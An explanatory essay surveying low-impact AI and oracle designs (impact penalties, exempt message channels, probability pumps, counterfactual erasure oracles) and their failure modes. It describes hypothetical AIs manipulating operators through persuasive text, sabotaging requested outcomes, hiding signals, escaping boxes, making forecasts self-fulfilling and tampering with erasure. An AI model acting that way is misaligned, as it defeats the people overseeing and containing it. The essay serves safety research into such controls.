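# Letting an AI system's intended impact pass only through human decisions

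## Why a penalty on impact also blocks the impact people want

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's score in proportion to how much the system changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it as a guard against goals that sound harmless but become dangerous when a very capable system pursues them. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) note in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and "cure this person's cancer" with killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

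The usual remedy is to write exceptions into the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone. That list has to grow as the system becomes more powerful, and a single omission might be enough for a disaster. An impact penalty makes this list unnecessary. An AI that is allowed to change very little will filter some messages or kill some cancer cells and leave the rest of the world alone, including the parts its designers forgot to mention.

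A penalty that measures only how much the world has changed applies to the intended impact, which is the change users want, as well as to the side effects.

### The score and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR

The term u measures how well the AI does its job, such as filtering spam. The penalty R measures how far the AI makes the world depart from some reference world. The weight μ sets how many points each unit of impact subtracts from u. The AI chooses the plan it expects to give the highest U.

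For this to work, u needs an upper limit. If u rose with every message filtered, a plan that filtered enough of them could outweigh almost any penalty. So Armstrong and Levinstein cap u, design it so that a score near the cap is fairly easy to reach, and leave R uncapped. Suppose the cap is 1 and doing nothing earns a u of 0 and causes no impact, for a total of 0. A plan beats doing nothing only if μR is smaller than u. Since u never exceeds 1, any plan the AI prefers to doing nothing has an impact below 1/μ.

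The reference world, or baseline, in this design is the one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To make the comparison well defined, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting the AI with a signal sent down a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI can then compare what it expects of the world if the signal got through with what it expects if the signal was blocked.

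Any act permanently rearranges atoms, so R has to exclude most differences. One version of R measures how much the AI's presence shifts the probabilities of a very long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Only predictable shifts count. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's mood then tips a very close election, the AI has still had a low impact, because many other small things could have tipped it.

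Naiff and Goel (2023) review the faults of several baselines in *Low-impact agency*. An AI that compares the world with its state at the start has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If the baseline is a world in which the AI stops acting from now on, then the baseline for a self-driving car entering a bend is a crash. Under the never-switched-on baseline, an AI that has already made a large change gains by reversing it, whatever harm the reversal does. Comparison with inaction is still the common choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as typically setting a baseline, often one where the agent takes no action, and penalising departures from it.

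### The comet

Stuart Armstrong had already illustrated the clash in a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*. In his example, a comet is heading for Earth. The world's governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim precisely. They ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates and want nothing else from it.

In the baseline world nobody switches the AI on, the laser misses and the comet makes the planet uninhabitable, so the penalty measures distance from a ruined Earth. For example, the probability that people can live on the planet a year later is close to 0 without the AI and close to 1 with its coordinates, which is nearly the largest possible difference. The post's own test gives the same result. The test is whether a far more capable version of the AI, given all the information in a slice of the world fifty years later, could tell if the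 AI had ever run. It could, because the planet would still be habitable. In a later post, *high impact from low impact* (2015), Armstrong accepted that saving the planet from an asteroid with certainty does not count as reduced impact.

Worse, the penalty can give the AI an incentive to defeat the purpose of the request. Suppose u rewards the AI for stating the right coordinates. The AI scores well by stating them, but it scores even better if it also makes sure that nobody fires, as long as this sabotage changes less than saving the planet would.

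Armstrong and Levinstein say that nobody can define harmful impact in advance, which was the reason for penalising impact in general instead of only the harmful kind. The general penalty was attractive because it seemed to need no theory of what people value. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who has worked on measures of side effects, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that a measure of impact probably cannot be both independent of human values and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. In the comet example, the distance between a saved planet and a wrecked one is the same whichever is the baseline, so only someone who cares about the people on it can say which way the AI should move the world.

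### Turning the penalty down

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that designers can safely solve this problem by lowering μ, the weight on the penalty. The designers would start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it little by little until the AI does something useful. But nobody knows the right value or how fast to approach it. The designers might lower the weight a million times without effect, then skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one with the next step. In the 2013 post, Armstrong expected most weights to produce either an AI that pursues its goal as if there were no penalty or "a complicated way of doing nothing", and he found it unclear what would happen in the transition between them.

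Suppose that saving the planet from the comet counts as 1,000 units of impact. Sending the coordinates can beat sending nothing only if the ceiling of 1/μ is above 1,000, so the weight μ has to be below 0.001. At that setting, a plan with 900 units of impact can also beat sending nothing, and many catastrophes are smaller than the difference between a living planet and a dead one. The penalty still pushes the AI towards the lower-impact of two equally good plans, but it no longer rules out high-impact plans.

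Smaller jobs face a different obstacle, because news that the AI has done something may spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole later course of AI development. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of people rushing to build more AIs after a single correct answer. Armstrong and Levinstein would run the AI in a sealed room, so that outsiders cannot tell whether it is on and its mere existence does not count against it. But a useful answer would still reveal that it is on. They conclude that μ may have no safe range, with the AI bound either to do nothing or to have a large impact. This argument is strongest for the first system of its kind. Where people consult such systems every day, one more answer is hardly news, and only the answer's consequences remain a concern, though in the comet case those are large enough to be an obstacle by themselves.

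Choosing the weight is still an open problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalise an agent for departing from a cautious default action, as judged by a set of weaker overseers. They too note that too little weight permits unsafe actions and too much paralyses the agent. They therefore adjust the weight as the agent works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after safe actions, at a pace that holds the long-run failure rate to a target the users choose. In trials on code-editing tasks and on text-based games that record ethical violations, the failure rates were close to the targets. These results are good evidence for agents whose mistakes people can observe and survive, but not for cases where people could not recover from the first failure.

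### Leaving the acting to people

The alternative is to let the AI advise and have people act. An advice-only system, which the literature usually calls an oracle, outputs only answers, predictions or plans. In the human decision step, a person reads the output and chooses whether to act on it. In the comet case, the AI would print a set of coordinates, and the laser's crew would decide whether to use them.

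Having a person act on the AI's answer does not by itself remove the penalty. An AI that can work out where to aim the laser can presumably also foresee that the crew will fire it, so the saved planet is still a consequence of its answer. Human involvement does not make the answer safe either. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an AI confined to answering questions can still affect the world through its answers, and that a skilled one might trick or persuade its users into giving it more control. So the designers also have to change what the AI's score takes into account, and they have proposed three ways to do this.

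- Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the message, so that the penalty ignores what the AI's answer says and still covers every other effect the AI has.
- Armstrong and O'Rourke score the AI as if its answer were unread, by rewarding it only on the rare occasions when a machine hides the answer from everyone and marks it.
- Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of its released predictions never feed back into its training and it has no stake in what follows.

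Of these proposals, only the exemption amends an impact penalty. Armstrong was uneasy about it, and wrote in *high impact from low impact* that a special output channel "feels like cheating". The unread-answer and training proposals can drop the penalty, because they are meant to remove any incentive the AI might have to choose an answer for its effects.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

An AI that only gives advice still needs a score that favours good advice. The standard tool for predictions is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true belief.

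Squared error is the simplest example. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let the forecaster's loss be the square of the gap between that number and the probability it reported. A forecaster who believes that the event has a probability of 0.8, and who reports r, expects a loss of

0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.8)²

The squared term on the right is zero when r is 0.8 and positive for any other report. An honest report therefore has an expected loss of 0.16, and any other report has a higher one. The 0.16 comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, so no choice of report can remove it. For a belief q, the smallest expected loss is q(1 − q). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this result for its scoring.

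Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, contrast squared error with the plain size of the error, under which a forecaster can gain by exaggerating. The same contrast for a belief of 0.8 looks like this:

| Reported probability | Expected loss, squared error | Expected loss, plain error |
|---|---|---|
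| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under plain error the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty that it does not have.

The guarantee depends on the forecaster having no influence over the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, stress that earlier work assumed this, although a public forecast about the stock market can move the market. If reporting 1.0 would make the event certain, doing so lowers the expected loss from 0.16 to zero, so the rule rewards the forecaster for bringing the event about. A forecast can have this influence when people read it and act on it.

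### Where opinion divides

Researchers disagree about whether these designs separate intended from unintended impact or move the risk to the message and its reader. Some think exempting the message is enough, since the design closes every other route and leaves people only the message to guard. Supporters of unread-answer schemes would go further and judge the AI as if nobody ever read its answer, so that it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Bengio and colleagues rely on training, and argue that a predictor can forecast what people will do without having any preference about it. Others hold that the human decision protects only when people can check the advice before they follow it. The most sceptical view is that the danger has only moved, because people who act on a very capable AI's advice can change the world as much as the AI's own actions would.

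## The view that it is enough to exempt the message and penalise everything else

Armstrong arrived at the exempt channel because his earlier designs for a low-impact AI produced nothing that anyone could use. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a post from early 2013, he imagined an AI that builds a paperclip inside a sealed box. After an hour an antimatter bomb destroys the box, and the penalty depends only on how the world looks after the explosion. The AI can build its paperclip without penalty, but nobody gets the paperclip. A commenter pointed out that if somebody could get it, an AI under a strong penalty would either refuse to build it or build it and try to stop anyone from finding out.

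Armstrong answered this problem in November 2013 with *Reduced impact AI*. The design lets the AI change the future by any amount through one output, such as the signal on a particular wire, and penalises every change it causes in any other way. Armstrong and Levinstein defend this kind of permission by arguing that people often know the effect they want much more clearly than the harms they need to rule out.

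### Why exempt a message and not a result

A more obvious exemption would cover the task itself, so that the AI isn't penalised for any consequence of finishing it. *Low impact*, a reference page by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers this exemption for an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People should be able to notice that their cars are pink, and their noticing is a consequence of the finished job. But if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, the spread of the nanomachines is also a consequence, so the exemption permits both. Telling them apart seems to require a judgement about which consequences are good, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

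A message is a much smaller exemption. Armstrong's design exempts only the effects of certain words or numbers coming out of the channel, so it fully penalises the effects of nanomachines that the AI releases itself. The AI could still send instructions for building them, but a person would have to read and follow those instructions.

### Comparing two worlds that contain the same message

Write X for the event that the AI's start signal gets through, and ¬X for the event that something blocks it. Describe each possible world w by V_w, the values in that world of the long list of varied quantities. Without an exemption, one version of the penalty is

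R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is the largest gap, over all possible sets of values, between the probability of that set with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the message O by adding it to both sides:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The formula now compares a world where the AI ran and sent O with one where the AI never ran and O arrived anyway.

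In the comet case, suppose the probability that people can live on the planet a year later is 0.99 if the laser's crew receives the right coordinates and 0.01 if it does not. Without the exemption, the gap between the worlds with and without the AI is 0.98. With the exemption, the crew in the world without the AI also receives the right coordinates and fires, so the probability is 0.99 in both worlds, the gap is zero, and the AI receives no penalty for saving the planet.

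Suppose the AI sends the coordinates and also copies itself onto computers around the world. In a world where the AI never ran but the same coordinates arrived, there are no copies. Network traffic, electricity use and other quantities differ between the two worlds, and the AI is penalised for the difference.

The exemption also covers the news that the AI exists and works, which could by itself make the impact of a useful answer too large. People learn this news from the coordinates and the resulting survival of the planet, both of which are exempt. *Reduced impact AI* suggests that designers could add other sources of news to the channel, such as a camera feed of the AI at work, though Armstrong warns that filming the AI would not be safe.

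*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a more general way to describe such exemptions. It starts from a diagram of causes and effects, selects some of the paths from the AI's action to its goal, and counts only the influence that travels along them. In these terms, Armstrong's exemption removes from the penalty every path that runs through the message. The 2022 paper instead removes from the AI's goal the paths that run through some delicate part of the world, so that the AI gains nothing by controlling that part. Armstrong's exemption leaves the goal unchanged, so an AI that scores points for a destroyed comet still gains from whatever its message leads people to do.

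### Where the other message comes from

If the AI is off and nothing else can write on the wire, the probability of O is zero. The term P(V_w | ¬X, O) is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. The designers therefore need something else that can write on the wire when the AI is off. In the 2013 post this is a noisy gas, whose random pressure changes type out characters.

The gas would almost never type anything sensible. A commenter on the post calculated that its probability of typing a given 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹. The formula still works as long as the probability is above zero, because it concerns what would follow if the gas had typed the message.

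Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, noticed that the tiny probability causes a different problem. Suppose somebody learns that the start signal failed but a sensible message came out anyway. It is far more likely that something else, such as a passing cosmic ray, switched the AI on than that the gas typed the message. Even if the chance of such a stray start were 1 in 10³⁰, it would be 10²¹¹ times as likely. So a world that fits both ¬X and O is almost certainly one in which the AI ran. The formula then compares two worlds in which the AI ran, and because they barely differ, the AI receives almost no penalty even for taking over the planet.

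Armstrong's repair is to write Õ for the same message typed by the gas and by nothing else. Under the 2013 post's own test, in which a far more capable version looks for traces of the AI fifty years later, the AI now has to keep this ratio close to 1:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

Here S is the state of the world in fifty years and B is what people knew beforehand. A ratio of 1 means that anyone who already has the message learns nothing more from S about whether the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula has plain O on both sides, so it needs the same correction.

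The repair does not fully rule out strange explanations for the message. The same commenter pointed out that the gas might have typed it because somebody was manipulating the gas, or because the scene was a simulation. Both are improbable, but far more probable than 1 in 10²⁴¹. An AI that measured its impact against such a world could badly misjudge its effect on the real one. Shorter messages would make the coincidence less extreme, and Armstrong's later designs replace the gas with something that can write sensibly.

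The people who receive the message must also be unable to tell where it came from. If the laser's crew knew that a gas had typed the coordinates, they would ignore the coordinates, the comet would hit, and the saved planet would count as the AI's impact again. The sealed room therefore also serves to hide the message's source. Armstrong told a commenter that people should get no useful information from the setup except through the wire.

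### How well the penalty closes the other routes

One commenter asked why anyone would bother with this design when they could lock the AI in a box with a single output. Armstrong agreed that the two differed little for the moment if the box was very well sealed, but he saw promise in a restriction that did not depend on physical containment. In the comet story, the AI can move around and nobody has seriously tried to contain it. A cleverer AI is more likely to find a gap in a physical box, but under the penalty it is also better at foreseeing its own side effects and has a reason to avoid them. In the discussion under *The AI, the best human advisor*, a post from July 2015, Armstrong said he liked the approach because it could control an AI that was able to leave its box.

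Commenters on the 2013 post looked for ways around the penalty. One imagined an AI that does as it pleases for 49 years and spends the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate the missing decades of art and engineering, make new people with false memories, and replace the light that had already left the Earth. This reply is convincing for a takeover of the planet, but less so for small acts that leave few traces. The same commenter suggested checking the world after sixty years as well as after fifty, and Armstrong proposed checking the whole period in between.

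The result also depends on how the designers measure impact. Naiff and Goel explain that some later measures look at what the AI itself can achieve, and that an AI can get round a limit on its own power by building a second AI that has no such limit. A measure based on the state of the world, such as the long list of quantities, avoids this problem because it also counts what the second AI does. But *Low impact* describes a fault that Armstrong found in comparisons with inaction. If two AIs are each ready to finish the job if the other stops, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference.

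All these measures rely on the AI to estimate its own impact. Naiff and Goel warn that it has an incentive to alter its model of the world until its plans look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the possible answer that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too.

### Three things the AI could send

Even if the penalty works perfectly, it does not cover the message. Suppose that the AI's score is U = u − μR, that μ is 0.1, and that u is the probability that the laser destroys the comet. Let R be zero when the AI has no impact outside its message. The AI believes that it could improve the laser's aim by taking control of the world's telescopes, and it has three options:

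| What the AI does | u | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the coordinates | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sends the coordinates and secretly takes over the telescopes | 0.99 | 5 | 0.49 |
| Sends the coordinates with a text that persuades the operators to hand over the telescopes | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The penalty stops the secret takeover, because the AI would lose half a point and gain only 0.04. The persuasive text leads to the same takeover but incurs no penalty. In the comparison world, the gas has typed the same text, and the operators hand over the telescopes too. The takeover happens in both worlds, so it cancels out, just as the saved planet does.

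A heavier penalty would not help. If μ were 10, the secret takeover would score −49.01, but the persuasive text would still score 0.99. If u were capped at 0.95, the coordinates alone would score the same as the coordinates with the text, so the AI would have no reason either to add the text or to leave it out. If the designers had some way of recognising correct coordinates, they could also reward the AI for those instead of for a destroyed comet, and the text would then gain it nothing.

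Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this weakness. They call the design an "unsafe output channel" and say that it blocks the AI's other routes of influence without making the message safe. Armstrong told one commenter that an AI could take over through the channel, and that the design makes the channel "the only unsafe part of the system". Their claim is therefore that people can guard one known channel more easily than every possible one. This is an advantage when the message is a pair of numbers. But when the AI can write anything to people who are inclined to follow its advice, it may be able to use the message to do everything the penalty was meant to prevent.

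### Narrowing the channel or charging for it

Armstrong's first remedy is to let the AI send only coordinates, which rules out the persuasive text. Commenters on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI might still hide a second message in the timing of the electrical pulses, or aim the laser so that a smaller comet destroys a city. Armstrong answered that an AI with the goal of saving all humans would gain nothing from hitting a city.

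Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe system that only solves the equations. If the AI has to work out the physics, even a "correct" coordinate could be dangerous, because it might affect the world in a way the designers never considered. Restricting the output also limits what people can ask. One commenter pointed out that a pair of numbers can't answer the question of how to build a laser on the moon and aim it within twelve months.

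Another remedy is to penalise the AI for its impact through the channel, but at a reduced rate. Armstrong mentioned this idea in 2013 and left it for later. Suppose again that saving the planet counts as 1,000 units of impact, and that the penalty inside the channel is 0.0005 points per unit. Sending the coordinates alone then incurs a penalty of 0.5 and scores 0.45, still better than doing nothing. The persuasive text raises u by 0.04, so it is worth adding only if its extra impact is below 80 units. The reduced penalty would therefore deter the AI from talking people into something with a very large impact, but not from talking them into handing over the telescopes, which adds only 5 units.

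The designers would also have to choose the rate, and they know no more about the right value than they did about μ. Any penalty for the planet's survival again gives the AI an incentive to state the coordinates and then make sure that nobody fires.

### Exempting success instead of the message

In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong argues that a sensible message is strong evidence that the AI ran, so a penalty that counts the message will suppress it, but that exempting the message makes it dangerous. He proposes exempting the success of the advice instead and counting the message in the penalty again.

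This requires a better stand-in than the gas. Armstrong imagines a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain. It has three weeks to think and sends its own message if the AI is off, so a sensible message no longer shows that the AI ran. But an AI designed to keep its impact low will now imitate the emulation as exactly as it can, and its advice will be no better than the emulation's.

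To get better advice, the designers compare only worlds in which the advice worked. Suppose they ask how to make ten million dollars in a year, and the emulation has a 0.1% chance of giving advice that succeeds. If the money arrives, they announce that the advice was good. Write A for this announcement. The penalty becomes

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

*Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015) replaces the emulation with something much simpler, the name of a stock. The users want to know which of a thousand stocks will rise most in the coming year. The AI names one if it is on, and otherwise a simple program names one at random. The users buy that stock, and they make the announcement if it beats all the others.

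With the AI off, the chance of the announcement is exactly 1 in 1,000. If turning the AI on raises it to 0.8, the announcement becomes 800 times as likely, which would normally count as a large impact. But the formula compares only worlds in which the announcement happens. Whether the AI was on or off, those are worlds where a stock's name came out, people bought the stock, and it did best. They differ in whether the name came from good advice or luck, but are otherwise alike, so R is close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI in this role a "probability pump", because it raises the chance of a result that people might have reached anyway.

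The change also penalises the persuasive text. The random program only prints the name of a stock, so no lucky world contains an essay persuading people to hand over telescopes. If the AI wrote one, the essay's effects would be a difference between the two worlds, and the penalty would cover them. It would also cover sabotaging the other 999 companies to make the AI's own choice win.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. They note that telling an AI to make the announcement happen would be very dangerous, since the announcement is only loosely connected to what people want. Here the announcement is a test of success in a world without the AI, where nobody has a reason to fake it. If the AI tricked people into a false announcement, its world would differ from the lucky world, in which the stock really won.

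Armstrong sets two conditions for this method. The goal must not have too large an impact, or the AI could hide other effects inside it. The chance of success by luck should also be above about 1 in 10,000, because odd explanations become important when it is much lower. The comet case fails both conditions. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, and if each of two coordinates could take a thousand values, a random pair would have a one in a million chance of being right. So the method suits a choice among modest options but not the emergency for which Armstrong designed the exempt channel.

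Lucky advice can also do harm. One commenter on *The AI, the best human advisor* noted that a plan for getting rich might work by causing a market crash or a civil war from which the users profit. The commenter argued that allowing less probable successes makes the advice more effective but also raises the chance of an unwanted outcome.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more direct test in a comment on the post about the thousand stocks. In 1% of cases, chosen at random, nobody runs the AI. In another 1%, the AI runs and its output goes straight into a shredder. The AI receives a penalty if an observer could later tell these two kinds of case apart. Nobody reads a message in either, so any difference must come from the AI's other effects. This measures the same thing as the exempt channel without needing a gas to type a sensible message. Christiano would use a further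 2% of cases to check whether an evaluator can distinguish the AI's message from a human's, so that the AI has to write as a person would. In the remaining 96%, people use the output as intended. He was not optimistic about preventing side effects with this kind of mechanism, but thought his version would at least be simpler.

### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to aim the laser without an exempt channel. One AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser will miss because it has no y-coordinate, so she can give the correct x-coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both coordinates arrive and the laser hits. Neither AI has to believe that the other is off. *False thermodynamic miracles*, another of Armstrong's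 2015 posts, explains how an AI can know that a signal will get through and still act as if it will not. Let M be a very rare event in which random noise overwrites the signal. The AI gets a constant score C if M does not happen and its normal score u if it does, so it maximises P(¬M)C + P(M)u. It cannot change C or the probability of M, so it acts as if M were certain. The two-AI scheme stops each AI from hiding anything in its coordinate that would be dangerous with the other AI off. However, a plan to do nothing if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if he is on would also count as low impact for Alice. The scheme also breaks down if the AIs are robots that can look around. Each would see the other at work while having to act as if it were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

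## The view that the AI should be judged as if its answer were never read

Under the exempt channel, the AI can raise its score by persuading people, because the score depends on what they do after reading its message. Unread-answer schemes are meant to prevent this by scoring the AI as if no one had read its answer. The idea began in 2012 as a way to measure impact, and in 2017 Armstrong and O'Rourke adapted it to reward accurate answers.

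### Reading the answer after the AI is gone

In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong asked readers to help him define an impact penalty, and one replied with a story about an advice-only AI. Somebody asks the AI whether a certain computer program will ever stop, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Because the AI has to keep the world as it would have been without the AI, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

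Paul Christiano objected that the penalty depends on what the AI expects, and that the AI would not expect a sneeze to stop a particular hurricane. But the same problem arises when the AI can foresee the effect. If it could tell that its answer would make a researcher break up with a partner, the penalty would give it a reason to bring the couple back together by any means.

Christiano's own proposal stops measuring impact before anyone reads the answer. The AI works in a well-insulated box, and the penalty compares the world outside the box with and without the AI's actions over the next hour. After thirty minutes, the users destroy everything in the box except a small memory that holds the answer. They read the answer only when the hour is over. The breakup then happens too late to affect the penalty, so the AI has no reason to prevent or reverse it.

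The AI might still release something that hides for an hour and then acts. Christiano thought this would be hard without predictably affecting something outside the box during that hour, as long as the users thoroughly destroyed the contents. He was much less confident about the answer itself. An AI that wanted its users to press a reward button could fill the memory with whatever text would make them press it. A smaller memory leaves less room for such text but doesn't change the AI's motive for writing it.

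### A message written to be wiped

In *an oracle standard trick* (2015), Armstrong tried to remove the motive by applying the rare-event method he had used for the two AIs and the laser to the AI's message. The message can then affect the AI's score only in the rare case where a random process erases it before anyone reads it. He recommended this as a default precaution for every advice-only system whose design allows it.

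Commenters worried that an AI with a false belief about its readers would make mistakes elsewhere, but Armstrong replied that here too the method doesn't require the AI to believe anything false. Another commenter thought it reckless to separate what an AI believes from how it acts. Armstrong answered that he had changed only what the AI values, not how it makes decisions, and that an AI that rewrites itself is much more likely to keep its values than to keep an odd decision procedure.

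One commenter asked why such an AI would send any message at all. An AI whose only goal was to affect its readers would have no reason to, and another commenter considered this silence a safe failure. To get useful answers, the designers have to give the AI a goal that a message can achieve even if nobody reads it. Accurate forecasting is such a goal, because a machine can compare a forecast with what happened even if no person has ever seen the forecast.

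### The erasure design step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke based their design, known as a counterfactual oracle, on this kind of automatic scoring. Suppose an investor, Alice, wants to know what a company's shares will cost in a year.

1. Alice gives the AI her question.
2. The AI produces an answer, and a device keeps it hidden.
3. A random event, which the AI can neither predict nor influence, decides whether erasure happens.
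4. If erasure happens, nobody ever sees the answer. A machine waits until the year is over, compares the answer with the real price and rewards the AI for accuracy.
5. If erasure does not happen, the AI receives a reward of zero, whatever it answered. The device shuts the AI down, and only then does Alice read the answer.

Erasure can be rare, so Alice nearly always gets her answer. The design is a defence against self-fulfilling forecasts. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* (2019), an online discussion of the design, recalls Armstrong's example of an AI that predicts a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction is perfectly accurate.

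Write F for the share price in a year, o for the AI's answer and S(F, o) for the score that the machine gives. Let E be the event of erasure, and let I_E be 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R′ = I_E · S(F, o)

In every case without erasure this is zero. So if 𝔼 stands for an expected value, the reward that the AI expects from answering o is

𝔼(R′ | o) = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]

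The AI's answer cannot change P(E), because it cannot affect the random event. The answer cannot change the share price in the erased case either, because nobody reads it. The AI therefore does best by giving the answer with the highest expected score in a world where nobody reads it.

Suppose the score is the squared error with a minus sign, so that S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Write m for 𝔼(F | E), the price that the AI expects if erasure happens. Then

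𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (o − m)²

As with squared error for probabilities, no answer can remove the uncertainty in the first term, so the best answer is m = 𝔼(F | E).

For example, suppose that without a published forecast, the price is equally likely to be $40 or $60. An answer of $50 then has an expected squared error of 100, and an answer of zero has one of 2,600. If Alice announced the answer and the machine scored the AI against the resulting price, an answer of zero could bankrupt the company and so have no error. Making erasure rarer doesn't change how the answers rank, because P(E) multiplies every answer's expected score by the same factor.

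Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, writes out the condition behind the derivation. With the letters used here, it is that for any two answers o and o′,

P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′)

Once erasure has happened, the answer makes no difference to the outcome. The same post shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that only predicts the next observation in a sequence can receive a special signal whenever erasure happens. To answer a question, it predicts what will come next assuming the signal has just arrived. Users can also compare this prediction with the one it makes without that assumption. If the first is $50 and the second is $10, they know that publishing a forecast would change the price a lot.

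### Why persuasion earns nothing

Suppose Alice's AI replaces the forecast with a text that would persuade her to connect the AI to the internet. If erasure happens, nobody reads the text, and the machine gives it a bad score because it contains nothing useful about the share price. If erasure does not happen, Alice might connect the AI, but it has already received its score of zero.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as switching at random between two modes. In reward mode, the AI has an incentive to influence the world but can't, because nobody reads its answer. In read mode, its answer can influence the world, but the AI has no incentive to use it that way because the reward is always zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the scheme as two copies of the world, one where people read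 the answer and one where they don't. Only the copy where nobody reads it affects the reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence the other.

In reward mode, the AI still has an incentive to make its forecast come true, and the design relies on it having no way to do so except through its answer. If the AI could also trade shares, it could push the price towards its forecast and receive the reward even though nobody had read the answer. Erasure therefore prevents only influence through the reader. The impact penalty with an exempt channel covers other kinds of influence but leaves that one open, so in principle each design could protect against what the other misses.

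The random event also has to be secure against tampering by the AI. If scores run from 0 to 1, the AI can earn a positive score only when erasure happens, so it would gain by making erasure certain. With the negative scores in the share-price example, it would gain by preventing erasure.

### One question at a time

In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a commenter imagined an AI that gives the same persuasive message in reply to every question. Sooner or later Alice would read it, do as it said and let the AI have as much reward as it wanted. Armstrong answered that the AI's reward covers a single question. If Alice is going to read the message, the episode ends first, so the AI gains nothing from her reaction. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward, so they can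 define it to stop at the end of the episode. This answers the objection if the AI pursues exactly the reward it was given, but a trained system might come to care about something slightly different.

Alice must also not repeat the question after an erasure. If she did, and read the second answer, the share price in the erased case would depend on an answer she had read, which the design is supposed to rule out. Another commenter suggested that the AI could assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong pointed out that the AI would then base its answer on a very improbable world. If each erasure has a probability of 1%, three in a row have a probability of one in a million, and by then Alice is likely to be frustrated and behaving oddly. He preferred to make erasure rarer, so that she seldom has to go without an answer.

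### Unread accuracy and unread impact

Christiano's one-hour box measures the AI's impact in a world where nobody has read its answer, so the penalty does not count what readers do. This lets the AI give an answer with large consequences, but the box gives it no reason to make the answer true. The erasure design instead scores the answer's accuracy in such a world, which does give the AI a reason to be truthful. Christiano's later shredder test, like the box, measures only impact.

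A simple example shows the difference. Suppose an AI can give an honest answer or a manipulative one, and neither has any impact until somebody reads it. The honest answer would score 0.9 for accuracy if nobody read it and 0.8 if people did, because their reactions make the outcome harder to predict. The manipulative answer would score 0.2 if nobody read it and a perfect 1.0 if people read it and made it come true.

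| How the designers score the AI | Honest answer | Manipulative answer | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after people read | 0.8 | 1.0 | Manipulation |
| Accuracy after people read, minus a penalty for impact measured as if unread | 0.8 | 1.0 | Manipulation |
| Accuracy only on erasure, which has a 1% chance | 0.009 | 0.002 | Honesty |

In the second row the penalty is zero for both answers, so it changes nothing. In the third row the AI expects a reward of 0.01 × 0.9 from honesty and 0.01 × 0.2 from manipulation. Both amounts are tiny, but an AI that picks the answer with the higher expected reward will choose honesty however small the difference.

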